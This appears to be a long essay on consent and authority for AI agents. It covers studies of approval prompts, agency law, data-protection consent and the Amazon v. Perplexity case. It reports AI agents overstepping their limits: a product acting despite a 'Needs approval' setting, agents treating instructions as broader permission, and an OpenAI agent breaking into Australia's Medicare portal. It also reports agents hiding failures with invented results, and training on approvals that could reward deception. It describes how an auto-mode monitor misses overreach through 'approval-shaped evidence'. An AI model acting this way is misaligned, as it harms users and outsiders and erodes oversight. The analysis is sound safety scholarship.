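Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions like this one. Each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the requests were unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
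|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to spell out the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version quoted the user's original restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It left her to judge whether sending the attachment was acceptable.

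Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

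Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than real users, who seldom see a dangerous one. Spending 33 seconds on each of 50 prompts would also take almost half an hour, and few people who use an agent to save time will do that.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead them to do so, and found similar problems. Prompts that hid an action's effects contributed to 31 of the cases. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Automatic approval of every action contributed to 80 of the cases.

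### Setting rules in advance

If people make poor decisions when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

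The first group decided on every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who decided on every action blocked about 60%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

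It is unclear why people who had set rules were more permissive when the agent asked. They may have assumed that any request that reached them had already passed a filter. The simulation involved no real money or messages, so people may be more careful in their own lives. But all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so a company can't use that feeling as evidence that its permission settings protect anyone.

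Some participants contradicted answers they had given about example actions before the simulated day began. Under "ask" rules, they later received 56 requests for excessive actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them. A recorded "approve" doesn't show whether a person changed her mind after seeing the details, in which case the later answer may be the better one, or just wanted to get through the day's requests.

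### Is a habitual yes consent?

Lawyers usually define a waiver as intentionally giving up a known right. Someone who approves an agent's actions out of habit might be consenting to the particular action, waiving the chance to check it, or doing neither. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each approve 200 commands in an afternoon, and one of those commands deletes their employer's customer database.

Ana reads the prompt, understands that the agent will delete the database, and approves, wrongly believing that nobody needs it any more. If nothing misled her, she has consented to the deletion, even though her decision was unwise.

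Ben has decided that reading prompts isn't worth his time, so he clicks "Approve" on all of them, knowing this is risky. He has waived his chance to check, much like the person in Randy Barnett's comparison who promises to do whatever is written in a sealed envelope. By the same reasoning, his approval covers the sort of command he could expect while fixing a web page, but not the loss of the database.

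Chloe read the first ten prompts, which were all harmless, and by the fiftieth she was clicking through them automatically. She hasn't consented to the deletion, because she didn't know about it, and she hasn't waived anything, because she never chose to stop checking.

The log is the same for all three. The testers who approved the planted command were probably more like Ben or Chloe than Ana, since anyone who read the command would have seen that it was dangerous.

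The difference hardly matters for routine steps. A developer who asks an agent to fix a web page has already permitted it to open and edit the page's files, so approval prompts add little to its authority. Prompts matter for actions that the original request didn't cover, but someone who approves out of habit is likely to miss these, so prompts tend to provide the least authority for the actions that most need approval.

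Chloe's employer can still reasonably blame her for approving commands without reading them, but that doesn't mean she consented to what the commands did. A provider that sends people 50 prompts in a session, knowing that few people will notice a dangerous command by the last one, has weak grounds for claiming that they agreed to what followed.

### Can an automated check replace the user?

Anthropic's auto mode reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorized. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The check treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code)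 doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

In Anthropic's internal tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than the user permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as permitted by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the check might treat the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls such misleading signals "approval-shaped evidence".

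These errors show that the check has to determine both whether an action is dangerous and what the user has permitted. It can hold the agent to what she has already permitted without further consent from her, but it can't create a permission she never gave. A prediction that she would approve has no more authority than a prediction that a patient would be glad to have had a treatment she refused.

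Anthropic's own data are fairly strong evidence that the check protects people better than prompts do. It blocked 800 of the planted commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work and an AI model graded the harm.

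A user can also authorize the check to decide for her. If she turns it on knowing that it misses some dangerous actions, she has accepted that risk. But on August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Claude Code users who had not set a default got a notice. Someone who dismissed the notice without reading it hasn't agreed to the arrangement in any strong sense. A better defense of the change is that it makes people safer, which doesn't depend on their agreement.

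The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A person who sees five serious requests a day may well read them, although the studies so far have not tested this directly.

### What an agent owes when it asks

The prompt that began this section said only "Cancel home policy?" A better version might read:

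"Should I cancel your Harbour home policy today? Your new policy starts on Friday, so the house would be uninsured for three days. Harbour charges £35 to cancel and may not take you back at the same price. I could set the cancellation for Friday instead, but I couldn't confirm whether the £35 fee would still apply."

The buttons would offer "Cancel today", "Cancel on Friday" and "Keep the policy".

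The prompt names the policy and the date. Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the exact action that will run, taken from the system's records, rather than the agent's paraphrase. If the details change after the user approves, the system should check again, because approval of a £35 fee doesn't cover a £90 one.

The agent should tell the woman that cancelling would leave her without insurance for three days, because that matters more to her than the cancellation itself. It should also tell her whether she can undo the action, as Salerno and colleagues suggest. A confident but wrong statement of the consequences could mislead her, so she should be able to open the policy document it is based on.

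An agent may not need to ask before taking an action that is easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews and accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This approach can't undo a password leak or a fire that happens while the user is uninsured, so an agent still has to ask before taking an action that risks such harm.

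**Alternatives.** With only "Approve" and "Deny", the woman might accept the gap in cover to get rid of the old policy. The option to cancel on Friday lets her end that policy without the gap. *Montgomery* required doctors to mention reasonable alternatives for much the same reason.

An approval prompt should show the user what the agent couldn't confirm. If the agent guesses a fee or leaves it out, the user has no reason to check it. The prompt should also show when the agent doesn't know where a file came from or what a script will do.

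**Refusing should take no more effort than agreeing**, and the agent should carry on with any work the refusal doesn't affect. It also needs to understand what the user refused. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues denied several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits he had tried to set. A refusal might rule out one command or every way of getting the same result. If an agent proposes cancelling a user's insurance policy and she taps "Keep the policy", it must not end the policy by stopping her direct debit.

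**An agent should not keep asking until the answer changes.** Suppose a tired user has a 20% chance of approving something she doesn't want each time an agent asks. If her answers are independent, the chance that she approves at least once in five requests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The agent can therefore get a yes from most such users just by persisting, and that yes is weak evidence of what they want. It should ask again only if something relevant has changed, and it should say what. Attackers may exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

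A prompt that meets all these duties takes longer to read, so the agent must ask less often. It should ask only about actions that are serious, hard to reverse or outside what the user requested. For some decisions, even a very good prompt isn't enough. For example, someone about to guarantee a relative's debt still needs the independent advice discussed earlier.

### How developers' rules compare

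The major developers broadly agree that agents should ask before serious actions but not before trivial ones. They differ on which actions they count as serious and on what the person can do when the agent asks.

OpenAI's rules for Operator, its web-browsing agent, had three levels, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it worked only while the user watched. It declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent platform lets a developer choose between a simple confirmation and "return of control", in which the user can change the details before the action runs. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should reach a human reviewer.

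Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* includes human control and alignment with user expectations among its five principles for agents. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to avoid stopping needlessly during long tasks, but says that pausing for a person to confirm is generally most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, similarly tells them to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones.

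Amazon's return of control comes closest to offering alternatives, because the person can correct a request instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. OpenAI's refusal of some tasks protects even users who would have approved them without reading. Microsoft's rule saves users' attention, but it depends on the system recognizing which actions are serious.

Products don't always behave as their settings suggest. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", yet it sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the user's request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in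 advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, opened Gmail without giving the user a chance to approve or deny it.

The inference about the draft may have been correct, since someone who asks for help with an email has probably permitted a draft. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects a prompt before the product acts. If the product sometimes infers her approval instead, she can't assume that it has done nothing just because she hasn't seen a prompt. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to create an appearance of control while reducing users' actual control.

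### When approval becomes a training signal

Developers often train AI models on human feedback. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. A company can use clicks on "Approve" in the same way. This works if people approve good actions and refuse bad ones, but if they approve whatever looks fine, the model learns to propose actions that look fine, whether or not they are good.

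A model could write either of two messages about the woman's new policy: a correct one, "I couldn't confirm that this covers floods, so please check page 14," or a wrong one, "Everything is in order." Careful reviewers might approve the correct message 90% of the time and the wrong one 20%. Tired reviewers might approve the correct message 70% of the time, because it makes work for them, and the wrong one 95%. Training on the tired reviewers' approvals would push the model toward the wrong message, although nobody intended to make it deceptive.

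Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a possible cycle in which tired people approve confident summaries and simplified plans, training produces more of them, and people then find even less reason to look closely. A model might also learn which failures its users seldom notice. The paper cites tests in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or unsupported results.

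They present the cycle as a possibility and don't show that approval clicks have caused it in any deployed agent. Each step is still plausible. The testers' answers show that people approve dangerous requests, and the study of Claude conversations described earlier found that users rated potentially harmful conversations more highly than average.

The evidence on habituation gives little sign so far that people are adapting to agents as they did to search engines. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, and the code reviewers commented less over seven months. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, saying that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent needs them to authorize actions as it works.

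A developer can reduce the problem by measuring the quality of approvals before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and auditing past decisions. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that at work this is a form of surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff.

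Rewarding results is safer still when the developer can observe them. For the insurance assistant, the developer would check whether customers ended up with a gap in their cover, which matters more to them than whether they tapped "Approve".

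## What an AI agent may agree to in a person's name

An assistant that asks its user fewer questions has to make more decisions itself. Suppose the woman in the insurance example types "Cut my insurance costs" and goes to work. By evening, her assistant has registered her with a comparison website and clicked "I agree" to terms that include an arbitration clause. It has given three travel insurers her name and her diabetes diagnosis, which it found in her email, and it has cancelled her home policy. She saw no approval prompts, so her only consent is the instruction she typed.

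The question is whether those four words gave the assistant authority to do what it did. Courts have answered that question many times for brokers, employees and other people who act for someone else.

### How one person can bind another

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), another of the American Law Institute's summaries, describes agency as a relationship in which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under her control. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that the principal must perform.

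A human agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what she has said and done. No instruction covers every detail, so actual authority includes implied authority to take the steps a task normally requires. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken plant included authority to deal with their housing and transportation.

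*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although two other services would have charged $100 and $75. He probably had authority to spend that much, because the boss stressed the deadline and didn't mention cost. If the boss had set a $100 limit, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50 himself, as Desai and Riedl point out in a similar example.

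Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority and the principal's own words or conduct led to that belief. Suppose a customer tells her insurer that her brother handles her policies, and later tells him privately never to cancel one. If he cancels one anyway, the insurer can rely on the cancellation because it had no way to know about the private instruction. Desai and Riedl note that without such protection, principals could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the bad ones, and outsiders could never rely on an agent.

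A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats the act as authorized from the start. She can ratify by saying so or by her conduct, for example by keeping the benefits. But ratification generally doesn't bind her if she was unaware of material facts and didn't realize she was missing them. She also can't ratify only part of a transaction.

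A person who waits too long can lose the chance to ratify what an agent did without authority. In *Grover & Grover v Mathews* (1910), a broker renewed a company's fire insurance without authority, and the company tried to ratify the renewal after a fire. The English court held that this was too late, though a later judge doubted the rule. If an AI assistant buys insurance without its user's authority, it may also be too late for the user to approve the purchase after a loss.

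A principal can usually revoke an agent's authority at any time. The agent's actual authority ends when he learns of the revocation, but his apparent authority can last longer. The insurer that heard about the brother may keep relying on him until it has reason to know that his authority has been revoked.

The agent owes the principal loyalty throughout the relationship. If a principal sends her agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he can't bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference. Because of this duty, she can give shorter instructions, without listing every way he might profit at her expense.

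### Which rules fit software

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent in the legal sense. Desai and Riedl likewise point out that software can't consent to a relationship or worry about being sued. They therefore use agency law as a list of goals and dangers for engineers, instead of applying its rules directly.

Software can make binding contracts for the people who use it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract by interacting "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program can also make a contract with a person. A user therefore can't deny that a contract exists just because no human was paying attention, but section 14 doesn't settle which contracts a user's instruction covers.

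The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) goes further. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, wrote it for countries to adopt, and it has no force until they do. The parties to a contract can agree on who answers for an automated system's actions; otherwise, an action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose. Under an optional provision, the other side can't rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known that the person didn't expect it. So if the woman's assistant agreed to pay £4,000 for a £400 policy, the insurer probably couldn't hold her to the price. If it agreed to an unwise but ordinary-looking policy, this rule wouldn't protect her.

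The table shows roughly how the rules of agency change when the agent is software.

| Part of agency law | With a human agent | With software |
|---|---|---|
| How it begins | Both sides agree | The user turns the software on |
| Actual authority | What the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted | What a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood |
| Apparent authority | Protects an outsider whom the principal led to trust the agent | Much the same, if the outsider knows that software is acting for her |
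| Ratification | The principal approves afterward, knowing the material facts | Much the same, but she may depend on the software's own report for the facts |
| Revocation | Takes effect when the agent learns of it | Can take effect at once if the software checks before each act |
| Loyalty | The agent owes it | Only the company behind the software could owe it |
| Exceeding authority | The agent may have to pay | The user, the company or the outsider bears the loss |

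The last row shows the biggest gap. A human broker who pretends to have authority may have to compensate the outsider he misled, but software has no money to do so. If the outsider acted reasonably, the loss will often fall on the user, and the provider's terms may make her answerable for what its software did.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear which methods the agent may use, when it should check with the user, and whether it can pass work to other agents. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

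Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because engineers can make software report what it does and leave it much less room to disobey than an employee has. Many purchases also go through an API, which lets one company's software accept certain requests from other programs. A seller can build limits into the API and refuse any order that exceeds them. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train assistants to be loyal to the user, because an assistant can meet the usual goals of being helpful, honest and harmless and still favor its owner.

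The case for limits is strong when an agent has to use an API. It is weaker when the agent clicks through ordinary web pages as a person would, because the seller may not know that software is placing the order.

### What "cut my insurance costs" authorizes

The woman's instruction could mean "find me something cheaper" or "go ahead and switch". A human broker who had never worked for her would probably come back with price quotes. But if her assistant switched her broadband last year after a similar message and she thanked it, it is more reasonable to read the instruction as permission to switch.

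The assistant needed an account to get quotes, and the website required every account holder to accept its terms, including the arbitration clause. Accepting them was probably within the assistant's implied authority. The answer would be different if arbitration had been optional. In *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners* (2024), a man had given his nephew power to make health care decisions for him. When the man entered a nursing facility, the nephew signed both an admission agreement and a separate, optional arbitration agreement. The California Supreme Court held that the power over health care didn't cover the arbitration agreement. An assistant that ticks an optional arbitration box while shopping for insurance seems to be in a similar position.

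American courts can't require special permission for arbitration alone. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky rule because it singled out arbitration agreements. The rule required a power of attorney to specifically mention waiving the right to go to court. Judges therefore have to read the woman's instruction as they would for any other term.

If the box was optional, the woman doesn't ratify the clause by reading the quotes, since she doesn't know it exists. She probably does ratify it if the assistant tells her about it and she keeps using the account. The assistant doesn't need to interrupt her about the terms of an account she can close tomorrow, but it should ask before accepting an optional clause that covers claims on her home policy, because one refused claim could be worth more than her house.

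Travel insurers usually ask about illnesses, and a policy may not pay if the customer hid one, so someone has to disclose her diabetes before she buys. But the assistant couldn't reasonably infer from "cut my insurance costs" that she wanted three companies to have her name and diagnosis before she had chosen any of them. It could have asked for quotes for an unnamed traveler of her age with diabetes.

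Ratification, or her approval after the fact, doesn't fix this. In contract law it can apply retroactively to the original act, but under European data protection law a company that relies on consent must have it before it uses the data. She can therefore consent only to what the insurers do with her diagnosis from now on. The assistant needed to ask her first, naming the insurers and the facts it would share.

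An assistant asked to lower the cost of home insurance has no authority to cancel the policy. Cancelling would cut the cost, but nobody who makes that request wants to give up the insurance. Desai and Riedl make the same point about a self-driving car whose only goal is safety, which it could meet by never leaving the garage. If the assistant has permission to switch policies, it can end the old one once equivalent cover has started, because paying for both would defeat the purpose of the request.

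Suppose the assistant then writes, "I've saved you £480 this year!" and she replies, "Great." She hasn't ratified the cancellation, because she doesn't know that her house is uninsured. If the message tells her this plainly and she keeps the refund for a month without objecting, she probably has ratified it. Her approval therefore means much less if the assistant reports only its successes. Even if she hasn't ratified the cancellation, the old insurer may be entitled to rely on the notice it received.

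### Whether consent to data use can be delegated

Even if the woman had told her assistant, "Share whatever you think is necessary," it might not have been able to give valid consent to sharing the diagnosis. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and doesn't clearly settle whether a competent adult can let someone else give it for her.

A homeowner could decide in advance that her AI assistant may give home insurers her address, the age of her roof and her claims from the last five years. The assistant would then only be passing on her own decision. This could count as valid consent if she knew roughly who would receive the data and what they would do with it. Similarly, India's data protection act allows registered "consent managers" to run platforms through which people give, review and withdraw their consent.

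When a person tells her AI assistant to "share whatever you think is necessary", the assistant makes the decision. Her instruction looks more like a waiver of the chance to decide, and it is unlikely to be valid under the GDPR for health data, where consent must be explicit if it is the legal ground. An insurer might argue that she was informed because the assistant read the privacy notice, and agency law often treats what an agent knows as known to the principal. That rule is sensible in commerce, where it stops a company from disclaiming what its employees know, but it fits badly here. Data protection law requires information so that the person herself can decide, and a notice that only her software has processed doesn't help her do that.

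The law accepts software that refuses on someone's behalf more readily than software that consents. In California, people can authorize an agent to opt out of the sale of their data, and can set their browser to send the same refusal to every site they visit. The difference makes sense because a person can correct a mistaken refusal, perhaps losing a discount in the meantime, but can't undo the disclosure of their diagnosis to a company after mistakenly consenting to it.

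### Passing a permission on and taking it back

Several programs may act on one instruction. The woman's assistant might ask a broker's agent for quotes, which might then contact five insurers' agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such problems. It warns that if she withdraws her consent halfway through, the message may not reach every agent, and those it misses will carry on as though she still agreed. If nobody defined the scope of her consent, agents could keep extending it to companies she never meant to deal with.

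Under agency law, an agent generally can't appoint someone else to do his job unless the principal has allowed it, and he can't pass on more authority than he has. Software agents should likewise keep a permission the same or narrow it each time they pass it on. If a woman lets her assistant share her claims history with home insurers, a broker's agent that receives it shouldn't be able to share it with a bank, even if the bank offers a discount.

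Whoever receives the permission must also receive its limits. American health privacy rules offer a model. A patient's authorization to release her records must describe the information, identify who may release it and who may receive it, state the purpose, and give an expiry date or event. Software could check an authorization like this before each disclosure.

Expiry matters because withdrawal messages get lost. If each agent passes on a withdrawal 95% of the time, the chance that it arrives after three transfers is 0.95³, or about 86%. But if every permission lapses after an hour unless her assistant renews it, an agent that never receives the withdrawal can act for at most another hour. The assistant can renew permissions without sending her extra prompts.

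If the permission lapses after the agent cancels her old policy but before it starts the new one, she will be uninsured. The system should let the agent finish a switch it has begun or, better, have it start the new policy before cancelling the old one.

Withdrawing consent does not retrieve data that an agent has already shared. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. The user may be able to ask it to delete her data, but only if she knows it has any. An agent can avoid much of this by sharing personal details only when a booking or purchase requires them. Jenkins and colleagues also suggest real authentication, instead of a yes-or-no prompt, for highly sensitive decisions.

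### The website has to agree too

A user can give her assistant only powers she has. Her permission lets the assistant act for her but doesn't oblige a shop to deal with it.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough to let an AI agent into the user's account on another company's site. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued when it didn't. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts. According to PPC Land, the court said in its order that Comet entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court thought this probably violated anti-hacking laws, even though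 the users had agreed.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, so the judges asked who was accessing Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with a tool, so Amazon's claims against Perplexity were likely to fail.

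The court didn't decide whether a user's permission can replace the website's, because it found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing the site. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, according to a footnote in the ruling that the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an AI company might still be liable under the anti-hacking law if it controlled its agent more closely or if its servers communicated directly with the website's.

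MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on September 10. Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that its access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

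Few of those customers will have read the conditions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they chose to shop without assistants. Amazon's better argument is that it may decide whom to deal with on its own site. That argument doesn't depend on the customers' agreement, and the pop-up gives them the notice that the conditions didn't. But the argument has limits. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman worries that ordinary people could face serious legal risk if every site set its own contractual barriers and they had to check them before each visit.

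Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself. Agency law partly supports this complaint, because it encourages agents to reveal whom they act for so that outsiders can decide whether to deal with them. An assistant that disguises itself as its user prevents the shop from making that decision. An assistant should identify itself, stop if the shop refuses to deal with it, and tell the user that she can place the order herself.

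### Broad grants and narrow ones

The woman could avoid most of that day's trouble by making her assistant ask her about everything. But switching one policy might take sixty steps, and people who get that many prompts tend to approve nearly all of them. Giving broad permission once, after a few minutes' thought, may be more meaningful consent than approving each step.

An agent may interpret a broad grant too generously. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do considerably more. A narrow grant, such as permission to spend up to £500, makes such errors easier to detect, because it is easier to check whether the agent exceeded the limit than whether it correctly understood the purpose of the task.

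Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), which many American states have adopted, a person can give an agent general authority over her affairs. But the agent can't make gifts of her property, change who will receive her insurance money when she dies or hand his authority to someone else unless the document expressly allows it. These acts are easy to abuse and hard to reverse, and a person who signs a general form may not have thought about them.

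An insurance assistant could work the same way. It would have general permission to read her policies, collect anonymous quotes and accept the ordinary terms of comparison sites. It would need her express permission to share health data, give up a legal claim, leave her without cover or pass her details to another agent. Where possible, the limits should be enforced outside the AI model. For example, a payment card can be set to decline anything above £500, even if the model misunderstands the instruction.

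Instead of "Cut my insurance costs", she could have said, "Find me the same cover for less. You can switch my home policy if the new one costs under £500 and starts before the old one ends. Don't share anything about my health without asking me." No list will include everything that matters to her, so the assistant also has to consider what she was trying to achieve, and ask her before a serious act if her wishes are unclear. This leaves some room for error, but much less than her original instruction did.

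## Whether users' acceptance can justify deployment

The woman in the insurance example can decide how much her assistant may do for her. A company might draw a much larger conclusion from millions of decisions like hers, namely that it has a right to deploy its system at all. The argument would run:

1. Very many people use the system.
2. By using it, they consent to its deployment.
3. Their consent authorizes the company to deploy it.
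4. So the deployment is legitimate.

The number of users is the least doubtful part of the argument that their acceptance justifies deployment. More than a billion people use AI. Some of them had little say in it, such as workers whose employers require an AI tool and people who get an AI summary above their search results without asking for one. A careful company would leave them out of its count, but many users would remain.

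### From use to consent

Political philosophers have long argued about whether people can consent to something just by using it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Few people have ever explicitly agreed to their government, so Locke added that they can agree tacitly. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways has agreed to obey its laws while there. Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults* explains that Locke also used tacit consent to justify taxes passed by a mere majority of representatives.

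Locke's idea of tacit consent would do little to justify an AI company's decision to deploy a chatbot. His traveler tacitly consents to follow the rules of the road until he leaves it, but he hasn't approved the highway's route. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot has agreed not to send spam with it, but she hasn't agreed that the company may offer it to everyone else.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that a person can't consent to something unless he thinks it depends on his choice, and most people think they were born owing allegiance to their rulers. He also argued that a poor peasant doesn't freely choose to stay in his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard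 a ship while asleep. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority, because to leave he would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish".

Most chatbot users are freer than Hume's passenger because they can close the app, but it is harder to get away from AI altogether. An employer may use a model to sort the job application of someone who has never opened a chatbot, and criminals may use one to write to her. Hume's point about belief also applies, since hardly anyone who opens a chatbot thinks the company's next release depends on her choice to use it.

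In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons explains when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces a new time for next week's meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The board members have all consented because they know he is asking for their agreement, they have a real chance to object, and objecting would do them little harm.

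Signing up for a free chatbot can meet these conditions for consent to receive the service, but not for consent to the system's deployment, because nobody has asked the user about that. To get tacit consent to deployment, the company would have to describe what it planned to release, warn people that it would take silence as agreement, and give them reasonable time and an easy way to object. It would also have to reach people who don't use its products and be willing to cancel the release.

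People may also use a system that they wish nobody had released. In an invented example, a hundred translators each earn £40,000 a year when a company releases a translation tool. A translator who used it while the others didn't would earn £50,000, and one who refused while the others used it would earn £20,000. If they all used it, competition would push prices down and each would earn £30,000. Each translator therefore does better by using the tool, whatever the others do, so they all adopt it, although all of them would have voted against its release. The release may still have been a good thing, because customers get cheaper translations, but the adoption rate is no evidence that the translators agreed to it.

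### What users can't permit

Even if every user validly consented to a chatbot's deployment, they could accept only the risks it poses to them, not the risks it poses to other people. A person can permit only what she has a right to refuse, so a tenant can invite a guest into her own flat but not into her neighbor's. Levinson and Pozen note that harm to outsiders defeats economists' usual presumption that a deal benefits society if both sides agreed to it.

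In June 2026, an outsider in Australia bore such a risk. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's research team had asked one of the company's agents to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI had recorded the incident by mid-August, and told the government on September 10 by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

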